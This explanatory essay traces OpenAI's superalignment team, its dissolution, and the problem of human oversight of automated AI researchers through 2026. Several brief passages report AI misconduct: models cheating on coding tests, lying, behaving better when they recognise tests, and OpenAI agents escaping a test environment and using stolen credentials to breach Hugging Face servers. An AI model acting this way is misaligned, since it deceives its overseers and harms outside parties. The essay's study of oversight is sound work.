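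On Anthropic's blog, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues wrote that an objective benchmark decides whether a fix works, "not a fallible human". In the paper version, they dropped "reliably" from the title, added "well-characterized", and wrote that pre-specified evaluations replace open-ended human judgement. The paper's wording is more accurate, because fallible people chose the benchmarks and AI models graded some of the answers.

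When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize, so people had to know enough about each failure to find several tests that measured it in different ways. They would also have to replace those tests as the tests became easy for more capable models.

The agents can only work on failures that someone has measured, and Chen and colleagues name new or rare failures as a weakness of the approach. Some of these may be too minor in today's models to justify a benchmark but dangerous in later ones. The study's human participants may not have been the strongest in the field. The researchers also tested general abilities only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so a method could have damaged other abilities. Anthropic added in its summary that audits like Petri are only proxies for real misalignment, and that the study did not test whether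 the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

### Two questions without a score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no benchmark to measure its success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet made public. One question was whether developers can control a model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when TabPFN, a model for tabular data, becomes less accurate on new data. Agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power to write a paper on each question. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

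The reviewers rejected both papers, confidently scoring the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6. The agents had completed all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable writing.

Spotting some faults took only careful reasoning. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "proof by example". Other objections required specialist knowledge. He recognised that the agent's supposedly new test was either one published method or part of another. He also noticed that the main text and an appendix described the test differently, and asked why the agent had rebuilt a rival method whose code was public.

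David Africa reviewed the personality paper. The agent had trained models on text typical of a trait, such as formality, and then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words. Africa pointed out that this was potentially circular, since the training could raise the count without changing much else. He also named a missing control experiment. He suspected that the agent had failed to produce certain harmful behaviours because the training data was poor, though he knew these behaviours were hard to produce anyway. But he found one result worth following up, which was that a model could pick up the style of misaligned answers without behaving badly more generally.

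Both reviewers had spent months on the question they were judging. OpenAI's hiring criteria for the superalignment team would have covered some of what the reviewers knew, such as how to run a sound experiment, but would not have ensured that a supervisor knew the literature of one narrow subject well enough to recognize that an apparently new method already existed.

The reviews were also slow. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because grading in such depth takes experts days. That roughly fits the earlier assumption that checking takes 5% of the time a person would need to do the work, which for a three-month project of 500 hours is 25 hours, or about three working days. The agents finished in six days, so an expert who needed three days for each review could keep up with about two agents while reviewing full time.

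AI reviewers found many of the same problems. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. But it listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Such a reviewer could save an expert time, but someone would still have to recognise which objections were fatal. Kirgis and colleagues also could not tell whether the AI reviewer recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper, because it was given no good ones.

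Ordinary peer review would be a weak substitute for these experts. Kirgis and colleagues cite two trials in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Leike had hoped to convince the scientific community with published evidence, but he could have learned little about any single result from quick reviews by people outside its exact subject.

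Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some members of the core team were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself to superintelligence. To check whether the choice of model and software had caused the mistakes, the team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol, which made many of the same mistakes but tested its ideas on more realistic data. The team also published the expert reviews, so other researchers can assess the specific reasons given for the low scores.

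### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own research

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that does well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction, while people still set the research priorities. OpenAI also reported how often its agents succeeded and how often people had to intervene, for tasks of different estimated lengths. These rates alone do not measure how much time people spent, since an intervention could be a one-line correction or a new experimental design.

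Anthropic has published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". Based on ratings by its own models, it estimates that the share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the definition behind this figure. Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result.

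Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of this without understanding the work. Intervention rates don't measure understanding either, because a researcher may step in after reading the code and seeing a flaw, or only because the program crashed. Neither company has published a measure of how well its staff understand what the agents produce.

There are signs that understanding is declining. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that people are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership of model-driven research" and that he barely looks at raw code any more. This is one person's view, but Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. If the same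 happens in research, supervisors who rely on the systems they supervise may lose some of the skill they need to supervise them.

### How human review changes as output rises

Bodkin and colleagues measured human attention in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that the typical regular contributor submitted almost tripled. People continued to review about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight.

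Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell much more sharply. By June 2026 the rate was 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with signs of AI use and 46% for the rest. If the total amount of code grew as fast as the typical contributor's output, reviewers were writing between 2% and 30% more comments overall, spread over nearly three times as much code. Reviewers seem to have kept approving the work but had little extra attention to give it. Fewer comments could also mean cleaner code, and Bodkin and colleagues call the decline only suggestive of reduced attention.

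Reviewing code also differs from judging research. A code reviewer mainly checks whether a change works as intended and is safe to add. Nguyen's main objection was that the agent's conclusion did not follow from its experiments, which would have been true even if all the code had been correct. Code review comments can therefore show that reviewers' attention is scarce, but not how much attention a research result needs.

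### A proposal to test what supervisors understand

Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI work to overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too advanced for experts. They know of no literature on scaling human oversight to such volumes, and no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production. In 2023 Leike left open the question of how a few dozen people would organise so much AI labour, and if Bodkin and colleagues are right, it was still unanswered in 2026.

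One proposal is the comprehension audit, in which independent auditors test whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. The auditors choose an experiment or a change to a system, study it, and call the team responsible to a meeting at short notice. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last 90 minutes. Team members may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. For every important aspect of the work, at least one of them must give an adequate answer.

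| Aspect of the work | What the team must show |
|---|---|
| Design, behaviour of the code, and how the team made its decisions | Thorough understanding |
| Main findings and analysis of the results | Good familiarity and proper care |
| Causes of a model's behaviour inside the network | No more than the field as a whole understands |

The standard is strictest for engineering and process, but the experts in the study by Kirgis and colleagues objected mostly to the choice of experiments and the conclusions. Bodkin and colleagues also say that errors of scientific judgement do not count as failures of comprehension. A supervisor who could explain every step of the rejected TabPFN paper might therefore pass the audit despite believing its mistaken conclusion. The audit would identify supervisors who approve work they have not understood, but would not show whether those who understand the work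 can judge it well.

The audits would have more power than the outside reviews Leike described, which could not stop anything. If a team failed an audit, the company would have to pause the release or internal use of any system that depended on the team's work until the team fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the responsible unit's right to release anything. The company's own managers would still have to enforce these penalties.

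Auditors would examine only a sample of the work. If a quarter of all pieces would fail an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits. Nobody has tried the method at an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors three months and about 1,000 hours, or roughly 45 hours per audit. At that rate, the 100 full-time supervisors in the earlier workload estimate could complete about 90 audits a week, while the system they supervised did 2,000 researcher-years of work.

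## What the team built before it was dissolved in May 2024

OpenAI's superalignment team lasted a little over ten months, from 5 July 2023 to mid-May 2024, less than a quarter of the four years OpenAI had given it. In that time the team hired researchers, OpenAI offered to fund alignment research elsewhere, and the team's two leaders fell out with the company's management.

### A team of about 25 people

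Leike's team had about 20 people in the summer of 2023, and he thought it might have 30 by the end of the year. The group studying generalization was still writing its first paper and looking for a manager. About 25 people remained when OpenAI broke up the team, according to Kahn's 2024 investigation for Fortune, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*.

At least four members had left by then: Leike, Sutskever, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. If both headcounts are about right, the team added roughly nine people in ten months, some possibly from elsewhere in OpenAI. This is close to the ten hires Leike had hoped for, though he had wanted them by the end of 2023.

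The remaining 25 were about 3% of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees in November 2023. If all 25 had reviewed full-time, they would have supplied 1,000 hours a week, or one hour for every 4,000 hours of AI work in the earlier workload estimate. That review was not needed yet because there was no automated researcher.

Some of the people who left had skills that would have been hard to replace. William Saunders, who left in early 2024 (Hetzner, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, 2024), had led the 2022 study of people looking for flaws with a critic's help, and few others had run an experiment like that. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever's Exit* (2024) reported that OpenAI had let Aschenbrenner and Izmailov go, after earlier moving Izmailov off the team. Both had co-written the weak-to-strong paper. A commenter under *Ilya Sutskever and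 Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a running record of the departures on an online forum, counted four of that paper's twelve authors among those who had left by May.

The team also had only one working leader for more than half of its existence. Sutskever never returned to work after the failed attempt in November 2023 to remove Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Some reports said he was still helping to lead the team remotely, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to the team's work and did not help direct it.

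### Grants for newcomers to alignment

OpenAI also tried to bring new people from outside the company into alignment research. It launched Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme, with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

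The money would have paid for five of the largest grants, 100 of the smallest, or 66 fellowships. Several dozen newcomers would have been a useful addition to a field with so few qualified people. The timing was also reasonable, since a student who took up a fellowship in 2024 would have finished it in 2025, and Leike wanted the automated researcher to be mostly ready by mid-2026. Some of these people might then have joined the outside scientists he hoped to convince.

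OpenAI was most interested in weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability and scalable oversight. It also listed honesty, robustness, evaluations, and whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. It did not list mathematical theory, although Leike had said that people who attempted it would get better at judging an automated researcher's attempts.

Of the listed topics, scalable oversight came closest to training supervisors, because a researcher who tests whether AI can help people find flaws will also learn a good deal about how people miss them. But OpenAI did not ask for a training course for supervisors, a test of who judges research well, or a study of how experts weigh conflicting evidence about safety. Applicants could have proposed any of these, since the list was open-ended.

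OpenAI's own hiring had the same emphasis, and neither the jobs nor the grants included any announced training in judging automated research.

### Four methods and their use to a supervisor

Leike told Wiblin that his team would not write many papers but would share interesting results when it found them. The team therefore probably did more than its published work shows.

The table lists four methods that Leike and his colleagues published. The first appeared shortly before OpenAI announced the team. The last two, which Leike co-authored, appeared in the summer after OpenAI dissolved it.

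| Method | How it works | Use to a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| AI explanations of neurons | GPT-4 describes what makes each neuron in a smaller model respond | Could help to reveal what a model is doing internally, if the descriptions were accurate |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A strong model trains on labels from a weaker one | No direct help; the aim is to get good results from a supervisor who makes mistakes |
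| CriticGPT | A model points out bugs in code | Direct help in finding flaws, with some false alarms |
| Prover-verifier games | A model learns to write solutions that a smaller model can check | Easier work to judge |

To explain neurons, the researchers ran text through GPT-2 and recorded how strongly each neuron responded to each word or part of a word. GPT-4 then wrote an explanation of each neuron based on this record. The researchers scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it alone to predict the neuron's responses to new text. One neuron, for example, responded to things connected with Canada.

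The researchers used GPT-4 to explain about 300,000 neurons. Leike pointed out that nobody would have hired people to do this, so AI was adding a new kind of inspection. But he said the explanations were on average not very good, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. GPT-4 also produced the predictions used to score the explanations, so the same blind spot could have affected both.

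CriticGPT and the prover-verifier games were more useful in practice. They would have helped a supervisor judge a short program or a solution to a school mathematics problem, but they would not have shown whether the system that wrote it could be trusted.

Leike told Wiblin that he was much more concerned about knowing precisely how aligned a system was than about making it more aligned. He thought much of the danger came from not knowing, because he did not expect anyone to want to deploy a system they knew was misaligned and wanted to take over the world. Of the four methods, only the explanations of neurons were meant mainly for checking a model by looking inside it, and they were the furthest from practical use. The four did not include the stress test with deliberately misaligned models, which would have shown whether such checks worked.

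### The dispute over computing power

Kahn's half a dozen sources said the team received far less than 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its share came from the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Between budgets, researchers could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute, but the sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests.

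Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn. Five sources said the problem worsened after the board crisis in November 2023, while another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

It was never clear how much the team should have received by then. One source told Kahn that OpenAI had not explained how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year. It might also have meant 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the total in the fourth.

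By mid-May 2024, an even schedule of 5% a year would have given the problem of superalignment about 4% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 New Yorker investigation, put the team's actual share at around 1% or 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. This is at most half of the even schedule, but it would fit a schedule that left most of the computing power until the end. The comparison is rough because the two percentages may refer to different totals. OpenAI's supply was growing, so 2% of what it had in 2024 would have been more than 2% of the July 2023 total.

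Leaving most of the compute until later would have made some sense. In the summer of 2023, Leike told Wiblin that he thought no existing method was ready to run at large scale. The compute was also not only for his team, and he suggested that another team might use most of it to scale up his team's methods. A small allocation to the superalignment team therefore does not prove on its own that OpenAI broke its promise.

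The refused requests are harder to explain this way. Leike had been "pretty confident" that his team could get more than the promised 20% if it had a good plan for using the compute. If asking for more GPUs was all it took to solve the problem, he said, "we've mostly won". Less than a year later, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and one of Kahn's sources said that the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI's leaders may have thought that the plans were not good enough, but they have not said so publicly.

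Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Leike's public statement supports their claim that the team was short of compute, but not the exact amount. There is therefore strong evidence that the team wanted more compute than it got, but much weaker evidence for any particular percentage.

A lack of compute would have limited what people could oversee with AI assistance. Leike told Wiblin that using more compute to help human evaluators would improve their evaluations. In the earlier workload estimate, supervisors with a good critic had a 40% chance of finding one decisive flaw. If OpenAI had only enough compute to run that critic on a quarter of the work, the chance would fall to about 11%, even if the supervisors used the time saved to make random checks.

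The chance would fall about as much if the critic examined everything but the supervisors noticed only one in seven of the flaws they read, instead of half. More GPUs would let the critic examine more, but they wouldn't help the supervisors notice more flaws. The amount of compute the team received therefore doesn't show how well its members could judge research.

The shortage of computing power also does not explain why OpenAI announced no training for supervisors. A trial with planted flaws needs people's time more than computing power. Leike said the 2022 experiment with human judges used GPT-3.5, which was already an old model in 2023. The team could probably have tested potential supervisors with the compute it had, although its researchers may not have had the time.

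### Who could refuse

In 2023, Wiblin asked Leike what would happen if his team feared releasing a model and the rest of OpenAI did not listen. Leike's answer relied on the nonprofit board, which could hold a model back despite a commercial reason to release it.

In November 2023, Sutskever and several other board members voted to fire Altman. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, quit in protest, and investors objected. Nearly all the employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever said he regretted his part in the decision. Altman returned after what Bloomberg described as a five-day crisis, and Sutskever and several other directors then left the board.

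This dispute is only indirect evidence of how the board would have handled a decision about whether to release a model or hand research over to one, because it concerned neither. But it showed that the board could have the formal authority to make a final decision and still be unable to enforce it. A board that tried to hold back a model worth a billion dollars a week, as in Leike's example, would probably face opposition from many of the same people.

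The superalignment team also lost influence over its budget. Other people decided whether to grant its requests for compute, and Kahn's sources said that Sutskever had been the only member with enough political capital to argue for them successfully.

Sutskever announced his departure on Tuesday 14 May 2024, and Leike announced his own within hours. That Friday, Leike said that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities, "until we reached a breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He thought the company should put much more effort into preparing for its next models, including work on security, monitoring and alignment. He wrote that safety culture and processes had instead "taken a backseat to shiny products". A person familiar with the situation told Bloomberg that Sutskever's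 exit was the last straw for Leike.

Leike complained about priorities and resources. He did not describe managers overruling his team's judgment that a system was unsafe. His account is evidence that the team had too little influence over how OpenAI spent its effort, but it does not show whether the team could have stopped a dangerous release.

Sutskever's farewell was much friendlier, and he said he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence that was safe and beneficial. Statements like this are hard to interpret because, according to Kahn, OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose their vested equity. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that the company had never taken back anyone's equity, and that it was changing the paperwork. Leike had wanted colleagues who felt safe criticising his team's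 whole approach, but these agreements discouraged people from criticising the company after they left.

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts". John Schulman, another cofounder, became the scientific lead for alignment, and Jakub Pachocki replaced Sutskever as chief scientist.

Altman and Brockman replied to Leike on Saturday 18 May. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported that they wrote that OpenAI did not yet know when it would reach its "safety bar for releases", and that it was acceptable if this delayed releases. In the full text, published in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*, they also named scalable oversight as a hard problem that OpenAI would have to solve. They promised to continue safety research "targeting different timescales"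 and cited the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had adopted in 2023 to organise its safety work.

Altman and Brockman did not respond to the complaint about compute or say who would judge an automated researcher's work. Their safety bar applied to releases, so it was unclear who would decide whether to trust an automated researcher that worked only inside OpenAI.

### Interrupted, never started, or spread across the company

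OpenAI may have been building the human oversight its plan needed and stopped too early for anyone outside to see it. The team had grown despite its losses and was developing critics to help human judges. Leike did not expect to need supervisors for a nearly finished automated researcher until 2026. He had also told Wiblin that the team would probably add new areas of research during the four years.

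The lack of any announced training is only weak evidence that OpenAI did not intend to train supervisors. If the chance that it did was 50% before looking at the record, and such an intention had a 25% chance of leaving some public sign within ten months, then finding no sign would lower the 50% to about 43%.

Some observers doubted that OpenAI had been serious about the team. One commenter on *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* called commitments like superalignment "safety-washing", meaning that OpenAI made them to look responsible. Another thought that factions within the company had wanted different things, and that the one most concerned with safety had lost power. This commenter argued that a company interested only in appearances would have spent the money on publicity and lobbying rather than on publishing specialised research that most politicians would never read.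 The second account fits the evidence better, since the team did produce useful research and its compute problems reportedly grew worse after the board crisis.

As far as the public record shows, the team worked on methods. The jobs called for machine learning skills, the grants were for technical research, and the papers tested ways to train or examine models. Leike told Wiblin that superalignment would "zoom in on the technical challenges", and he thought a small, dedicated team could make a lot of progress. That division of labour is reasonable if somebody else is preparing the people who will use the methods, but OpenAI named nobody to do that.

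OpenAI's research on critic models was also partly research on human supervisors. The CriticGPT study, for instance, examined why human reviews were worse than the model's. OpenAI could have used such findings to choose or train supervisors, and it may have discussed this internally, but in its published studies it used them to evaluate the critic.

OpenAI might also have found the people it needed elsewhere in the company, among the 100 or more working on the alignment of current models, mainly through RLHF. People who had trained ChatGPT on human judgements would have known a good deal about how raters make mistakes. If 100 of them had each spent a tenth of their week reviewing automated research, they would have provided 400 hours of review a week, as much as ten full-time supervisors. OpenAI also had other safety staff, including the preparedness team it launched in October 2023 to study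 catastrophic risks.

There is little evidence that OpenAI planned to use them in this way. Leike told Wiblin that work on the safety of current systems, such as preventing jailbreaks and monitoring abuse, took place "in the context of the ChatGPT product", while his own team was preparing for "alignment problems that we don't really have yet". Someone who can tell which of two chatbot answers is better may not know whether an experiment justifies trusting a more capable model.

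Spread across OpenAI, the superalignment researchers might have taught other teams what to look for, and they would have been closer to the people building the next models. Leike had expected other teams to scale up some of his team's methods anyway. But the reorganisation broke up the one group whose main purpose was to find out when an automated researcher could be trusted. To replace it, OpenAI would have had to give specific people the time to review such a system's work and the authority to stop its use. It announced no such arrangement in May 2024.

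## What became of the people, the work and the deadlines

John Schulman, the cofounder who became OpenAI's scientific lead for alignment in May 2024, had left by late August. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, named seven others who had resigned from work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work. The seven included Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Steven Bills.

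Her main source was Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI in April. He estimated that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety at the company and that about 16 remained. The eight people Goldman named, plus Kokotajlo, Leike, Sutskever, Saunders, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, make 14 departures. That matches the drop he estimated, although he didn't say exactly whom he was counting.

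Seven of the weak-to-strong paper's twelve authors had left OpenAI by August, up from four in May. So had at least four of the seven researchers who wrote the 2022 study in which people looked for hidden flaws with a critic's help. Few people anywhere had their experience in measuring how human judges fail.

Kokotajlo did not think the resignations were coordinated. He described people "individually giving up" as the company concentrated on products. But some members of the old team moved to other teams at OpenAI, where they could work on similar projects. Kokotajlo also told Goldman that people who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect". If he was right, this would have hindered Leike's plan to convince outside scientists with published evidence.

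### The programme at Anthropic

Leike continued the programme at Anthropic, where his team studies how to align an automated alignment researcher. Two of its main subjects are scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization. Kirchner, who had led OpenAI's prover-verifier study, also moved to Anthropic. He co-wrote Chen and colleagues' 2026 study of ten alignment failures with one researcher from Anthropic's fellowship programme and another from the University of California, Berkeley.

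The field therefore lost much less expertise than OpenAI did. A researcher at Anthropic can publish a better test for dishonest models, and OpenAI can use it. But the 2023 plan needed people who could examine an unreleased OpenAI model and have a say in whether OpenAI hands research over to that model. A researcher at Anthropic normally cannot examine the model and has no say in the decision.

### Leike's view in 2026

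In *Alignment is not solved*, a post from January 2026, Leike wrote that he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been. Early in 2025 he had been nervous enough to write an internal memo, because developers were training models more heavily with reinforcement learning and some of those models behaved badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests, and OpenAI's o3 often lied. By the end of 2025, newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google behaved much better, and Leike found that fairly simple changes to the training data could remove some kinds of misbehaviour almost completely.

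Leike's evidence came mainly from automated audits scored by an AI judge. He called this the best measure available but "very imperfect". Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which can make them look better than they are. Anthropic found and removed training data that was causing much of this recognition in Claude Opus 4.5. The model then recognised tests less often and behaved better, so Leike thought test recognition explained only a small part of the improvement.

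He did not think this solved the problem his old team had worked on. He thought developers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", because people could read and understand what the models produced. When people could no longer do that, improving a model would be like raising its score on a test that nobody could inspect or fully trust. His team had spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. His colleague Evan Hubinger also wrote, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), that most current models were fairly well aligned and that the hard part was still to come.

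Leike nevertheless wrote that the automated alignment researcher was "in sight". Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and doing most of the reading of model transcripts. Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had also been able to pass the team's brainstorming interview for job applicants.

The benefit from AI tools was still modest. In an informal poll around November 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If that was the most they would give up, the tools were making each remaining person about 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive. In 2023, Leike had hoped for a factor of at least 10.

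In the post, he also explained more clearly than in his 2023 interviews what supervisors needed to know. He expected that alignment researchers could follow the work of a human-level automated researcher because "it's our domain of expertise after all". By this standard, the supervisors would be experienced alignment researchers, but OpenAI had hired machine learning specialists without requiring alignment experience. He did not discuss how much of the work the supervisors would have time to read.

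Where judgement was difficult, Leike wanted to replace it with measurement. For example, researchers can score weak-to-strong methods by PGR and current models by automated audits. If research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, proved hard to automate, he suggested having models try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments. He thought decisions that required taste took up very little of his team's time.

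Jacob Pfau disagreed in a reply that he also posted under *Scalable oversight at Resolution*. He argued that the work involves this kind of judgement throughout. A model that writes code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns are interesting enough to report, and checking every such choice is impractical for people. Human science corrects many of these mistakes because different groups make different ones. Copies of one model may all make the same mistake, so repeating an experiment many times would not expose it.

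If Leike is right, people can delegate nearly everything and keep a small number of important decisions, but Pfau's view implies that they delegate many of those decisions along with the code. Leike became more cautious about measurement that spring. In April he wrote on X that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and that evaluating it requires research taste (Leike, 2026). He said this was why his team had given its automated researchers a problem in scalable oversight. Progress on it would help people supervise the less measurable work later.

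In May, Leike reported "some good progress on scalable oversight" in *The Evolution of AI Alignment Research Over a Decade* and said that more and more of his team's research was being automated. He recalled that when he started, more than ten years earlier, perhaps a dozen people worked on alignment, and only as a side project.

### The deadlines of 2025, 2026 and 2027

In 2023, Leike told Filan a goal for each of the last three years of the plan. The table compares these goals with what had happened by October 2026.

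| Deadline | What Leike wanted | What had happened by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Techniques that his team would trust to align the automated researcher, with mostly engineering left to do | Better control of current models by late 2025; little progress on hard fuzzy tasks |
| Mid-2026 | The automated alignment researcher mostly finished, if AI was capable enough | Agents that did well on measurable problems; no system that could do most alignment research alone |
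| Mid-2027 | The core technical problems of aligning superintelligence solved | Deadline not reached; Leike called the hard problem unsolved in January 2026 |

The 2025 goal is the easiest to assess because Leike has described that period. In early 2025 he was still worried that heavier training would make models deceptive. He became confident later that year, but about models whose work people could still read. The lack of progress on fuzzy tasks left a research problem to solve as well as engineering work. So he appears not to have had the techniques he wanted by mid-2025, even at Anthropic. OpenAI may have had unpublished techniques, but its later statements do not suggest that it considered the problem solved.

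The 2026 goal depended on AI being capable enough to do alignment research. Leike told Filan that if it wasn't, the project would take longer "for the best reasons", since weaker AI would also make the problem less urgent. That reasoning only partly fits what happened. By 2026, agents could do the engineering in a research project, but in the study by Kirgis and colleagues they still drew conclusions that experts rejected. Yet agents that couldn't do most of the research alone were already able to cause serious harm. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

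About nine months remained before the 2027 deadline. OpenAI was now aiming for a more general automated AI researcher by March 2028, some 20 months after Leike had wanted his alignment researcher to be mostly finished. He had allowed about another year to solve the core problem. If OpenAI needed as long after March 2028, it would finish around March 2029. Faster AI research could shorten that time, but unexpected difficulties could make it much longer.

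Leike had also told Filan that if OpenAI failed, "we have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal". That obligation does not arise until mid-2027. Both of the people who set the goal have left, so others at OpenAI would have to decide whether to honour that commitment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, came close to such an admission when it said that the company did "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems). However, it did not mention the 2023 goal.

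### An automated researcher by March 2028

OpenAI's newer goal dates from October 2025. Harvey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* that Altman wanted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. The Information attributed the exact dates to Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist.

Under the new plan, as under the old one, people would supervise an AI system that does research, and OpenAI hopes the system will help solve alignment. But the 2023 system was meant to work on alignment, while Leike left making AI more capable to others. The 2028 system is meant to work on both deep learning and alignment. OpenAI wrote that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher".

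This makes the supervisors' work harder in two ways. They would have to judge changes that make the next model more capable as well as research on how to control it. OpenAI would also have less reason to accept a weaker system that is easier to trust, because a system that improves its main products, unlike Leike's automated researcher, would help it compete with other companies.

OpenAI now describes the human role more explicitly than it did in 2023. It says people still choose what to work on and which findings to follow up, and decide when to scale up, halt or release a system. It did not specify how many people would do this once the automated researcher was working, what they would need to know, or how much of the work they would read. Some of these decisions may also pass to AI, since Fortune (2026) described the 2028 system as able to set its own research questions.

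OpenAI reported that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. If checking takes 5% of agent time, each person would need about an hour and a quarter a day to check everything, which is demanding but possible. At 20 days of agent time per human day, checking would fill the whole working day, and the ratio would pass that level if it tripled twice more. The estimate is rough because an agent may do much more or much less in an hour than a person does.

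The agents are also changing how researchers get help. OpenAI reported that attendance had fallen at several teams' sessions for helping colleagues with failing experiments, and that one team had stopped holding them. OpenAI saw this as evidence that agents were removing a bottleneck. That is probably true, but the sessions may also have let researchers notice problems in each other's work.

### Who can stop the work

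OpenAI showed in 2026 that it could stop some of its research. On 20 July it shut down the service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it later restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it restricted work on Astra, its most capable model at the time, because of early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities.

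These decisions required sacrifices, and they are better evidence of authority than anything in the superalignment team's record. But OpenAI made the July decisions after a serious breach. Leike's difficult case was a profitable model that experts worried about but could not prove unsafe. An organisation that reacts firmly to an attack might still give way in that situation.

The August restrictions also had a limited effect on total training. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training runs that OpenAI analysed. But researchers moved much of their work to other models, and the increase in computing power there offset about 85% of the drop. Supervisors who stop work on one model would therefore also have to monitor the others.

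OpenAI has changed who is responsible for such judgements several times. After dissolving the superalignment team, it announced a safety and security committee to make recommendations on critical decisions across all its projects. In August 2024 it added Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving and that OpenAI was putting safety and research under one vice president.

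Combining the two could help safety staff examine systems while researchers are still developing them. It also makes one executive responsible for both making progress and deciding when to slow it down, at least until a dispute reaches the board. A month later, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

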